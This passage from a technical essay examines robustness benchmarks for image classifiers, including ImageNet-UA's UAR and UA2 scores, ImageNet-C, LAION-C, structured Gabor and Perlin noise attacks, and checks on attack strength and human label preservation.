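If developers train on the test perturbations, the score measures how well the network learned those perturbations and may be a poor measure of how it handles others. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which training on one type of blur did not protect a network against other types. They discourage training on their fifteen corruptions and ask anyone who does so to state it clearly. They allow training on other distortions, including uniform noise. This leaves a loophole, since uniform noise also makes images grainy and is closely related to three of the fifteen tests.

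Kang and colleagues advise against adversarial training with their six attacks but encourage training with any others. Under the stricter rules of the 2023 version, a defence may not use the test attacks at all. It must also let the tester compute gradients, because a network that merely hides its gradients can look robust but still be easy to fool.

Kaufmann and colleagues provide the eleven extra attacks so that developers still have something to tune a defence on. Two of these, Fog and the attack based on Perlin noise, use random textures similar to Gabor noise. A defence tuned on them has not been trained on the test itself, but Gabor noise is less "unforeseen" for it than for a defence tuned only on, say, blur.

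### From accuracies to UAR and mUAR

The 2019 score compares a network with a defence that knew the attack in advance. For attack A, with $\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)$ as the accuracy of model M at the k-th distortion size, it is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Suppose an illustrative model has these accuracies under the Gabor attack:

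| Gabor size | 6.25 | 12.5 | 25 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference networks (ATA) | 84.0 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 66.2 | 44.7 | 14.6 | 369.1 |
| Illustrative model | 82 | 74 | 60 | 18 | 5 | 1 | 240 |

Its UAR is 100 × 240 / 369.1, or 65.0. Kang and colleagues published the reference values, so computing this score takes six evaluations and no adversarial training.

The model scores 65 even though its accuracy collapses at the three largest sizes, because the three smallest sizes supply 243.6 of the 369.1 points in the denominator. A model that matched the reference networks at the three smallest sizes and failed on every image at the larger ones would still score 66. The six separate accuracies are therefore worth reporting along with the UAR, since a score of 65 could be misread to mean that the model is about two thirds as robust as the reference at every size.

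The formula divides one sum by another. Averaging the six ratios instead would give the illustrative model a score of only 52. It would also give more weight to large distortions, but the result would be unstable. At the largest JPEG size, the reference accuracy is 1.1%, so a network with 3.3% accuracy would have a ratio of 300% there by getting about two more images in a hundred right.

The final score is the mean over the six attacks:

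$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{mUAR}=\tfrac{1}{6}\big[&\mathrm{UAR}(L_1)+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Elastic})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{JPEG})\\&+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Fog})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Snow})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Gabor})\big]\end{aligned}$$

If the illustrative model scored 50, 40, 30, 35 and 20 on the other five attacks, its mUAR would be 40. Kang and colleagues recommend using the ResNet-50 reference values for every architecture, so a newer network with much higher clean accuracy could score above 100 at the small sizes without any special defence.

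ImageNet-C also divides by a reference, but the reference is a weak network instead of a strong defence. The corruption error of network f on corruption c adds up its error rates E over the five severities s and divides by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mCE (mean corruption error) is a network's error divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the fifteen corruptions and expressed as a percentage. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 means that it makes, on average, about 77% as many errors as AlexNet. Dividing by AlexNet's error corrects for differences in difficulty between corruptions, since fog, for instance, hides more than a change of brightness does. It does not show what a good defence could achieve.

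Much of ResNet-50's lead over AlexNet comes from its better accuracy on clean photographs. To separate robustness from clean accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich computed a relative score, which subtracts each network's clean error from its errors on the corrupted images before dividing by AlexNet's result. On this score, ResNet showed almost no improvement over AlexNet and may even have been slightly less robust. UAR and UA2 don't correct for clean accuracy, so a rise in either can partly reflect better recognition in general.

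### What UA2 gained and lost by dropping the reference

The 2023 version abandons the reference networks. Its score is the plain mean accuracy over the set $\mathbf{A}$ of eight core attacks:

$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{|\mathbf{A}|}\sum_{A\in\mathbf{A}}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

An ordinary ResNet-50 gets 0.0% on JPEG, 4.4% on Elastic, 6.3% on Wood, 0.4% on Glitch, 0.0% on Kaleidoscope, 0.3% on Pixel, 0.1% on Snow and 0.9% on Gabor. The mean is 1.6%.

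The score is easier to understand because it is the share of attacked images that the network classifies correctly, and it no longer depends on how well a ResNet-50 was trained in 2019. The test suite is also easier to extend. The 2019 study had to train 48 networks against eight attacks, and it used only 100 classes because training took so much computation. Without reference networks, Kaufmann and colleagues could offer nineteen attacks and use all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

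Plain accuracy doesn't show how well a network could have done. An accuracy of 14% under Gabor noise could be a poor result or, as at the largest 2019 perturbation size, nearly as good as that of a network trained on that attack. Averaging plain accuracies also gives more weight to attacks on which trained defences do well. Suppose trained defences reach 80% on one attack and 20% on another. A network with accuracies of 60% and 5% has a higher plain mean than one with 40% and 15%, at 32.5% against 27.5%. Dividing each accuracy by that of the trained defence before averaging reverses the order, giving the first network a score of 50 and the second 62.5.

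In the actual 2019 benchmark, the division changes the scores less than this example suggests. The denominators range only from 356.2 for JPEG to 449.6 for Fog, because the choice of sizes had already made the attacks similar in difficulty. UA2 probably loses more by dropping the wide range of matched sizes. It is measured at one strength, where an ordinary ResNet-50 scores so close to zero that it can hardly be distinguished from a worse network. Reporting the low, medium and high scores together recovers some of that information.

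### LAION-C and models trained on the web

Rules against training on the test corruptions only work if developers know what is in their training data. Datasets gathered from the web, such as the captioned images in LAION, already contain blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms and easily found pictures with similar flaws. A model trained on such data may do well on ImageNet-C because it was trained on similar corruptions.

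Their benchmark, LAION-C, uses distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic rebuilds the image from small pictures of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts segments and colour channels and overlays horizontal lines.
- Vertical Lines rebuilds the image from bent vertical line segments, which keep its colours but break up its contours.
- Geometric Shapes covers the image with overlapping squares, circles and stars.
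- Stickers pastes unrelated image patches over the object.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that Glitched and Geometric Shapes resemble the Glitch and Kaleidoscope attacks in ImageNet-UA. None of the six perturbations is Gabor noise. Even Vertical Lines, which looks striped, replaces the picture's local detail instead of adding a small pattern to it.

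The designers set the five strengths so that the hardest level would leave either people or one contemporary vision transformer, ViT-B, guessing. They limited the task to 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and bottle, so that people could do it, and used 273 ImageNet photographs per category. Applying six distortions at five strengths to each photograph gives 131,040 images.

Three kinds of evidence suggest that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C is. Besides the search, Li and colleagues measured how far each test set is from LAION, using the Fréchet inception distance on image features from a CLIP model. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The models also performed worse on LAION-C, but this is weak evidence by itself, because the designers tuned the test to be hard, and a severe enough version of a familiar blur would be hard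 too.

The team tested 58 vision models. On ImageNet-C, average accuracy stayed close to or above 60% even at the highest intensity, while on LAION-C it fell much more steeply. Among nine models pretrained on LAION data, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other benchmarks of unfamiliar images. That calculation covers all intensity levels, so some of the spread may come from the levels rather than differences between models. The benchmark was also difficult for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models that are now several generations old.

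Low accuracy might simply mean that the distortions had destroyed the objects. To check, Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer pretrained on LAION and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 training photographs with the same six distortions:

| Distortion | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
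| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| None (clean photographs) | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The last column gives the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on each perturbation, and has the same role as the reference accuracies in the 2019 ImageNet-UA. The original model reaches 90% of this reference on Luminance Checkerboard but only 36% on Stickers. Li and colleagues treat the fine-tuned accuracies as an upper limit for ordinary models, although a different model or longer training could raise them. They also suspect that the fine-tuned model relies on cues that people would not use, so its accuracy shows that the images still contain information about the class, but not that people could recognise the objects.

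Nineteen students classified distorted images in a laboratory to allow a direct comparison between people and models. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and 2 seconds to answer, and they completed 11,400 trials. The best model and the best person did about equally well on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, though people beat every model at the strongest level of Vertical Lines. The best model did far better on Stickers, Geometric Shapes and Luminance Checkerboard.

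Li and colleagues present this as a turning point, because people had clearly outperformed models on unfamiliar distortions a few years earlier. But the result describes only the best of 58 models, and most models still did worse than people on Mosaic and Glitched. The time limit may also have lowered people's accuracy on cluttered images. Models and people also made different mistakes. Error consistency between them ranged only from 0 to 0.4, where 1 means that two observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would predict. A model that matches human accuracy on these six distortions may therefore still fail on a new texture that a person would tolerate.

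## How can one tell whether a suite measures robustness?

A network can fail a structured-noise test because it is fragile or because the noise has hidden the object. It can pass because it is robust, because a weak search missed noise that would have fooled it, or because its training images contained similar noise. People still recognised about 93% of the photographs under the Gabor noise in the 2023 version of ImageNet-UA, so hidden objects are a minor problem there. Weak search is a bigger problem, because the model with the best score kept 15% accuracy under an ordinary pixel attack but 0% under a stronger one.

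### Can people still recognise the object?

Kaufmann and colleagues used paid raters from an online platform to check whether the attacks preserved the images' labels. The raters saw clean photographs and photographs altered by each of the eight core attacks at medium strength. For each image, they picked a label from a list or marked the image as too corrupted, which took them about 4 seconds. Four people rated each image, and the majority answer counted.

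| Images | Correct | Corrupted or ambiguous | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.4% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Gabor | 93.4% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| JPEG | 93.4% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Pixel | 92.6% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Elastic | 92.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Wood | 91.4% | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| Snow | 90.0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Glitch | 80.2% | 16.0% | 3.8% |

The remainder is presumably the share of images that the majority labelled wrongly. (The printed average for attacked images is 91.2% correct, but the eight rows average 90.8%.)

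Gabor noise hides too few objects to explain the networks' failures. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classifies 0.9% of the images with this noise, and excluding every image that people got wrong would raise that to about 1% at most. Glitch is the only attack that often causes people to fail too, so 80% is a fairer upper limit for accuracy on it than 100%.

Kaufmann and colleagues do not give the number of images, but every percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 per row. The margin of error around 93.4% would then be about 2 points, so the difference between Gabor noise and clean photographs could be due to chance. The raters also marked slightly more clean photographs than Gabor images as corrupted or ambiguous, so they probably chose that answer for confusing photographs as well as damaged ones.

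The raters had a much easier task than the network. They knew that one label on the list was right, and the labels came from a subset of 200 classes (another caption in the same appendix gives 100), while the network chooses among 1,000. A rater who could see only some fur could pick "beagle" over "lorry" and "teapot", but not over twenty other hounds.

Majority voting can also hide individual mistakes. Suppose each of the four raters is right 75% of the time, independently of the others, and raters who are wrong all choose different labels. The correct label then gets the most votes whenever at least two raters choose it, which happens on about 95% of images. A majority accuracy of 93% therefore doesn't show that a single person would do as well.

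The study covers only medium strength, so it can't justify using the benchmark's high-distortion score. Kaufmann and colleagues also don't say which network they optimised the images against. If that network was fragile, the images may be milder than those the attacks produce against a strong defence.

The evidence that random textures preserve labels is weaker. Co and colleagues use the L∞ limit as a proxy for label preservation, so they assume that people can still recognize the images at an ε of 16. A tester could check this by asking people to classify a few hundred images, with similar classes as the answer choices, and reporting each person's accuracy instead of combining their answers by vote.

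### Would plain noise have done the same?

A texture's effect is informative only when compared with that of a plainer disturbance of the same size. Co and colleagues' control, ±ε white noise, has an L2 norm of about 4,656 on a 224-pixel image at an ε of 12, while a wave that peaks at 12 has a norm of about 3,292. Gabor noise with evened-out contrast should have a norm closer to the wave's. Clipping its peaks to the budget, as Co and colleagues did in 2018, may raise its energy, but not above that of the white noise, so greater energy can't explain why Gabor noise does more harm.

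Colour might explain part of it. Co and colleagues drew the white noise separately for red, green and blue, so the three values at a pixel partly cancel in its brightness. The average of three independent values of ±12 has a standard deviation of 12/√3, or about 6.9. If the Gabor pattern adds the same value to all three channels, nothing cancels, and a filter that responds to brightness receives a stronger signal whether or not the pattern has stripes.

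The formula for the Gabor noise gives one value per position and has no colour channel. This suggests that the noise is grey, but a program could still draw a separate pattern for each channel. A tester can check by comparing the red, green and blue channels of a generated pattern. If they are equal at every position, the noise is grey.

Colour is unlikely to account for the whole gap. In Tsuzuku and Sato's experiments, random noise with a budget of 20 changed fewer than half as many predictions as a single wave with a budget of 10. Doubling the noise is more than enough to make up for a factor of √3. Still, better controls would measure the effect directly:

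| Control | How to make it | What it shares with a grey Gabor pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Grey white noise | Draw +ε or −ε once per pixel and copy it to all three channels | Peak value and lack of colour |
| Shuffled Gabor noise | Move the pixels of a Gabor pattern to random positions | Every pixel value, and so both norms |
| Phase-scrambled noise | Keep the strength of each wave in the pattern but shift it by a random amount | L2 norm and power spectrum |

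Comparing grey with coloured white noise isolates the effect of colour, because the two have the same peak and energy. Comparing a Gabor pattern with its shuffled version isolates the effect of spatial arrangement. If a phase-scrambled version of the pattern does as much damage as the original, the power spectrum is enough to explain the damage. If it does less, how the waves line up also matters.

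To scramble the phases, a program takes the Fourier transform of the pattern, keeps the amplitudes, replaces the phases with random ones and applies the inverse transform. Opposite frequencies need opposite phases, or the result will not be real-valued. All three colour channels need the same phases to keep the noise grey.

Scrambling a Gabor pattern's phases also raises its peak value. A Gabor pattern that oscillates fully between −12 and +12 has a standard deviation of about 8.5. When the phases are random, crests coincide by chance in some places, so a pattern with the same standard deviation has peaks of roughly 30. Scaling it down to a peak of 12 leaves about a sixth of its energy. A tester therefore can't match the L2 norm and the peak at the same time, and should report one comparison at equal L2 norm and another at equal peak.

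What the comparison tests also depends on the texture. A sum of many randomly placed Gabor kernels already has nearly random phases, so scrambling mainly undoes the contrast correction. Perlin noise is a better test of whether edges matter, because scrambling destroys the sharp bands that the sine colour map creates.

### Did the attack search hard enough?

A weak search makes a network look more robust than it is. Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of 74.1% with a randomised grid search that used 1,000 forward passes per image, but only 7.2% with their gradient search. They don't name the network or the dataset, though 7.2% is close to the 7.4% they report for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

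One would expect this large difference in a space with many dimensions. Suppose an attack has 1,000 latent values, and moving each up or down changes the loss by the same small amount. The gradient gives the right direction for all 1,000. A random setting gets about half of them right, and its net effect is typically about 3% of the maximum, or 1/√1,000. Even the best of 1,000 random settings reaches only about 10%. Random search was far more effective for the textures in the 2018 paper because they had only four parameters.

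However, an attack can beat a random search and still be weak. The benchmark's results are also stable. Across five random seeds, UA2 had a standard deviation of 0.1 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.04 for one trained against L2 attacks. For the 2019 version, Kang and colleagues found only minor changes when they cut the attacks from 200 steps to 50. This stability suggests that chance has little effect on the results, but it doesn't show that the search is strong, because a search that always gets stuck in the same way would also give stable results.

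DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a large scale without labels, had the best UA2 in the 2023 paper, at 27.7%. It also kept some accuracy under PGD on the pixels, which is unusual for a model without adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore attacked it again with methods from AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks:

| L∞ budget | Adversarially trained ResNet-50, PGD | Same network, AutoAttack methods | DINOv2 (large), PGD | Same model, AutoAttack methods |
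|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 46.8% | 43.6% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 38.9% | 33.8% | 15.3% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | 23.9% | 18.4% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

The PGD results alone give reason to suspect that the search failed on DINOv2. Quadrupling the budget cut the ResNet-50's accuracy by about half but lowered DINOv2's by only about 2 points, and accuracy that hardly falls as the budget grows usually means that the search is failing.

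The attacks used to compute UA2 also rely on PGD, applied to latent variables, so DINOv2's score of 27.7% may be too high. We can't tell by how much, because the AutoAttack results cover only pixel perturbations. A structured attack with several restarts, adaptive step sizes and more than one loss function would be a better test of this model.

Another check uses patterns from a different network. If borrowed patterns do more harm than patterns optimised against the network itself, the direct search is failing. Kaufmann and colleagues tried this on 1,000 photographs with four networks. The accuracies under Gabor noise were as follows:

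| Network under test | Clean | Unoptimised Gabor | Optimised against one of the other three | Optimised against this network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 47.7% | 37.7–40.2% | 30.4% |
| ViT-small | 78.5% | 66.1% | 58.3–62.7% | 23.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1% | 72.8% | 66.5–67.0% | 34.2% |
| Swin-small, adversarially trained | 71.1% | 57.7% | 54.5–56.5% | 47.8% |

For every network, the direct attack does the most harm, so these results show no sign of a failed search. Borrowed patterns do more harm than unoptimised ones in all twelve pairings, so an attacker without access to a network's gradients could still benefit from optimising against a different network. For the Swin network, the benefit is only 1 to 3 points.

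Transferred attacks beat unoptimised ones on average over the eight attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that they do so consistently, but this is not true of every attack. Under Wood, for example, ResNet-50 is more accurate with patterns borrowed from ViT-small (57.7%) than with unoptimised patterns (55.7%).

### Is random Gabor noise harmful or not?

Kang and colleagues call the effect of their random attacks minimal, while Co and colleagues found large effects. The unoptimised results from 2023 largely resolve this apparent conflict, and for Gabor noise they support Co and colleagues.

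Without optimisation, Snow, JPEG and Pixel lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 1 point or less, while Gabor noise lowered it by 27.5 points. The three newer architectures were less sensitive to unoptimised Gabor noise but still lost 9 to 13 points.

Kang and colleagues may have seen little effect because each attack in their examples targets one wrong class. Suppose a random pattern causes errors on 30% of images, spread evenly over the 99 wrong classes of ImageNet-100. It would produce the target class on only 0.3% of images, and someone looking only for that class would conclude that the pattern had almost no effect.

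The two groups also randomise different things. In Co and colleagues' experiments, a new draw can change the width and direction of all the stripes at once, whereas in the 2023 attack it may only rearrange them. If so, most draws in the 2023 attack should do similar damage. Measuring the effect for the 2019 benchmark itself would require running its Gabor attack without optimisation at all six sizes and counting every error.

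### Does the score agree with other measures?

A new measure of robustness should partly agree with existing ones, but if it agrees perfectly there is no reason to use it. In the 2023 paper's comparison of six ResNet-50 networks, accuracy under the unoptimised attacks and accuracy on ImageNet-C give nearly the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The rank correlation between accuracy on ImageNet-C and accuracy under the optimised attacks is −0.66. Kaufmann and colleagues interpret this as a difference between average-case and worst-case robustness.

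Six networks are too few for a precise estimate, and the negative correlation depends on the two adversarially trained ones. Among the other four, the rank correlation is 0.2. Clean accuracy also has a strong influence on the ranking under unoptimised attacks:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under unoptimised attacks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 55.2% | 20.9 points |
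| Adversarial, L2 | 56.1% | 43.2% | 12.9 points |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 54.5% | 40.6% | 13.9 points |

The adversarially trained networks lose less accuracy than the ordinary one and rank last only because their clean accuracy is about 20 points lower. ImageNet-C and the unoptimised attacks may therefore agree partly because neither score corrects for clean accuracy.

Kaufmann and colleagues also compared UA2 with robustness to Lp attacks, which limit the Lp norm of the pixel changes. The two rose together among adversarially trained networks, but several networks without such training did well on UA2 despite failing under Lp attacks. This pattern is consistent with UA2 measuring something related to Lp robustness but distinct from it.

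However, two tests can also agree because they share a method. Both of these tests follow the network's gradients, so a network whose gradients don't lead PGD to effective attacks may score too high on both, as may have happened with DINOv2. Agreement with a test that doesn't use gradients would be stronger evidence.

### Has the network seen similar noise before?

*On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) studies whether training augmentations help mainly on corruptions that resemble them. It represents augmentations and corruptions in a common feature space and measures the distance from each corruption to the nearest sample of an augmentation. Error tended to be lower when this distance was smaller. The paper also tests several recent augmentation methods on new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C,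 and reports that robustness dropped significantly. A gain on ImageNet-C may therefore partly reflect similarity between the augmented training images and the test corruptions.

Familiarity with the test attacks can also raise scores considerably in ImageNet-UA. The 2019 version calculates UAR relative to a network trained against the attack. For each attack, Kang and colleagues found a defence with a UAR above 80, and often above 90, but their best defence trained only on L∞ and L2 attacks had a mean UAR of 50.9 over the benchmark's six attacks. If training included the test attacks, scores could rise by tens of points without any improvement against other kinds of noise.

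A tester using Gabor noise can look for such leakage by changing the wavelength in small steps. A sharp drop in accuracy just outside the range used in training would suggest that the network had learned to handle particular stripes. Testing with Worley noise, which has no stripes, would show whether the protection extends to other textures. Neither check requires the full training set, so both can be used on models whose developers don't publish it.

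### Does the score predict failures on real images?

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend UA2 as a measure of progress towards real-world robustness in the worst case. To support this, they compare it with ImageNet-C, Lp attacks and general progress in computer vision. None of these comparisons uses failures that occurred outside a benchmark, so they can't show that a network with a higher UA2 fails less often in use.

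An example that motivated both versions of ImageNet-UA suggests a direct test. Online advertisers alter their ads' pixels to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. A researcher could measure how well a set of ad-blocking classifiers withstands structured noise, wait for the next generation of ads, and count how many each classifier misses. Photographs taken through fences, window blinds or heavy rain would be more relevant to accidental failures.

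Such a study would have to allow for clean accuracy, since better classifiers tend to do better on everything. Let s be a model's score on the suite, f its accuracy on the difficult real images and c its accuracy on clean photographs. The partial correlation is the correlation between s and f that remains after removing the linear effect of c:

$$r_{sf\cdot c}=\frac{r_{sf}-r_{sc}\,r_{fc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{fc}^2)}}$$

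Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.7 with accuracy on the real images, and both have a correlation of 0.8 with clean accuracy. The partial correlation, controlling for clean accuracy, is (0.7 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17. Despite its correlation of 0.7, the score would add little to what clean accuracy predicts. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.17 could easily arise by chance, so a convincing study would need many more models or a much stronger relationship.

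## What do structured tests show that attacks on single images miss?

If a Gabor pattern within an L∞ budget makes a network fail on an image, a perfect L∞ attack with the same budget would too, because it could choose the same pattern. Random patterns can show how common failures are, whether the same failures occur across images and models, and which frequencies cause them. Patterns outside the budget test changes that the L∞ attack doesn't cover, and accuracy under the two can then differ greatly. In the 2023 paper by Kaufmann and colleagues, one network had 0.0% accuracy under the L∞ attack and 32.0% under the Gabor attack, while another, trained to resist L∞ attacks, had 38.9% under the L∞ attack and 1.2% under the Gabor attack.

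### The limit inside a pixel budget

Let $B_\varepsilon(x)$ be the set of all images that differ from image x by at most ε in any pixel value. Let $G_\varepsilon(x)$ be the set of images that a tester can make by adding a Gabor pattern with the same budget to x. Clipping to the range 0 to 255 only makes the changes smaller, so everything in $G_\varepsilon(x)$ is also in $B_\varepsilon(x)$. It follows that

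$$\min_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\;\le\;\min_{x'\in G_\varepsilon(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}$$

Each side is 1 if the network f gives the right label y for every image in the set, and 0 otherwise. A dataset's accuracy under a perfect L∞ attack can't be higher than its accuracy under the worst Gabor pattern for each image.

Structured noise gives an upper bound on a network's L∞ accuracy without using gradients. For 93.6% of images, at least one of 1,000 Perlin patterns with an ε of 16 caused an error in Inception v3. A perfect L∞ attack with the same budget would therefore leave the network at most 6.4% accurate.

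Real attacks are imperfect, so the bound is a useful check on them. Suppose PGD leaves a network with 15% accuracy, and a set of Gabor patterns with the same budget leaves it with 10%. PGD must then have missed a successful perturbation on at least 5% of the images. If the Gabor patterns left accuracy above 15%, however, that would not show that PGD had searched well.

### Whether failures exist and how common they are

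A per-example attack looks for one harmful perturbation for each image. If it finds one, the image counts as a failure, whether harmful perturbations are common or extremely rare. A sampled test can distinguish these cases. Let F(x,s) be 1 if pattern s causes an error on image x, and 0 if it doesn't. For a set of images X and a set of patterns S,

$$\text{mean universal rate}=\frac{1}{|X||S|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{s\in S}F(x,s),\qquad \text{input-specific rate}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_{s\in S}F(x,s)$$

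For example, two networks might be tested on four images, each under five patterns. On the first network, each image fails under one pattern, and on the second, each fails under four. The input-specific rate is 100% for both, but the mean universal rate is 20% for the first and 80% for the second. An attacker who has to prepare one pattern without seeing the images would succeed much more often against the second network.

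Co and colleagues also read the same table of failures one image at a time and found that some images almost always fail and others almost never do. A per-example attack that succeeds on every image would not have shown this difference.

Attacks often succeed on nearly every image when the network has had no adversarial training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers on several desirable properties, used a milder combination of attacks because AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) attacked eight ImageNet models with clean accuracies between 68.9% and 76.1%, seven of which had learned their features without labels. One strong PGD setting reduced all eight to 1.5% accuracy or less, while a milder one reduced them to between 25.7% and 42.4%.

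The eight models ranked in nearly the same order under both settings, so a smaller budget is another way to compare undefended models. But this comparison measures how large a perturbation must be before the worst one succeeds. Measuring how often a model fails under a given kind of noise, which is a separate property, requires random draws of that noise.

The share of Gabor patterns that cause an error depends on how the tester draws them. A tester who draws more long-wavelength stripes will get a different rate from the same network. If half of all Gabor patterns cause an error on an image, it does not follow that half of all perturbations within the budget would, because white noise drawn at random from the same budget does much less harm.

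### A network trained on gradient attacks

The clearest use of random textures inside a pixel budget is the test by Co and colleagues of Inception ResNet v2 with and without ensemble adversarial training. This defence uses attacks computed on several networks. The two versions have the same architecture and the same clean error. At an ε of 16, the error rates were as follows:

| Noise added | Ordinary training | Ensemble adversarial training |
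|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| White, any of 10,000 patterns | 38.7% | 37.5% |
| Gabor, any of 1,000 patterns | 81.1% | 72.7% |
| Perlin, any of 1,000 patterns | 87.0% | 79.4% |
| One strong Perlin pattern | 58.2% | 45.9% |

Gabor noise added about 61 points to the clean error before the defence and 53 after it, so the defence removed only about one in seven of these failures. It reduced the extra errors from the single Perlin pattern by about a third, from 38 points to 26.

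The defence may have helped more against that pattern because of its frequency. Co and colleagues report that the strongest Perlin patterns on the undefended networks had closely spaced bands, and that adversarial training partly protected against these. Broad stripes remained harmful, and Fourier heat maps of other adversarially trained networks show a similar weakness to low-frequency noise.

By the bound above, a perfect L∞ attack on the defended network would cause errors on at least 79.4% of images. Its error count would show that the defence was weak, but not that broad stripes were a particular problem. Co and colleagues conclude that defences should depend less on the particular input, since training against every type of attack is impractical. Their evidence comes from one defended network from the 2010s.

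*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) gives a more recent example of a defence that handles unstructured noise better than structured noise. Wasserstein-robust training, which prepares a model for the worst shift in its data within a set distance, had an advantage under Gaussian noise but did poorly under Perlin noise. The paper suggests that the training fails to model long-range correlations. However, the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, while the Perlin noise ranged from −1 to 1, so noise strength may explain part of the difference.

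### Patterns outside the pixel budget

The Gabor attack in ImageNet-UA has its own budget, which does not limit the change to each pixel. Kaufmann and colleagues found that their L∞-trained ResNet-50 had 33.8% accuracy under AutoAttack's methods at an L∞ budget of 4/255, but 1.2% under the Gabor attack. If every Gabor image were within 4/255 of the original, AutoAttack's methods would have missed a successful perturbation on at least 32.6% of the images. That is possible, but it's much more likely that the Gabor patterns exceed the L∞ budget.

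In both versions of ImageNet-UA, PGD optimises the Gabor noise separately for each image, so these scores do not compare gradient attacks with gradient-free ones. The difference between an L∞ score and a Gabor score comes from which perturbations are allowed and how well PGD searches them. A low Gabor score means that harmful stripes exist for most images, but it does not measure how many images a single pattern would affect.

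### A better L∞ score with a worse average

In the 2019 version, Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on L∞ or L2 attacks with increasing budgets, with these results:

| Training attack and budget | Clean accuracy | UAR(L∞) | UAR(L2) | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
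| L∞, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Raising the L∞ training budget from 8 to 16 improved the L∞ score by 6.5 points but lowered the mUAR by 4.7. Kang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to L∞ perturbations. They write that the L∞ score continues to rise with larger budgets, but it fell slightly between 16 and 32. The network with the best L∞ score had an mUAR of 37.5, while L2 training with a budget of 2,400 produced an mUAR of 50.7 and slightly higher clean accuracy.

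Lower clean accuracy is probably not the main reason mUAR fell. Raising the L2 budget from 1,200 to 2,400 lowered clean accuracy about as much as raising the budget from 8 to 16 in L∞ training did, but mUAR rose by 3.9 points.

A tester could have found this problem with one ordinary L2 attack on single images, though. The UAR(L2) of the L∞-trained networks fell from 72.0 to 60.0 over the same step, a larger drop than in mUAR. The six-attack average adds evidence that the loss extends beyond the two standard pixel norms, but it doesn't show that every attack became more effective. L2 training, for instance, substantially improved the scores for every attack in the suite except Fog.

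The structured attacks are more informative about networks without adversarial training, whose L∞ scores are all close to zero. Kang and colleagues compared two versions of ResNeXt-101, a large convolutional network, one of which had been trained on about a billion images. They also tested SqueezeNet, a very small network:

| Network | UAR(L∞) | UAR(L2) | UAR(Gabor) | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
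| SqueezeNet | 5.2 | 11.2 | 4.4 | 12.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 13.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, a billion images | 3.0 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 19.0 |

The extra data barely changed the scores under the two pixel attacks but raised the mUAR by 5.6 points. SqueezeNet would have ranked first on an L∞ test but ranked last on mUAR. All these scores are low, so none of the three networks is robust.

### L2 training and the JPEG attack

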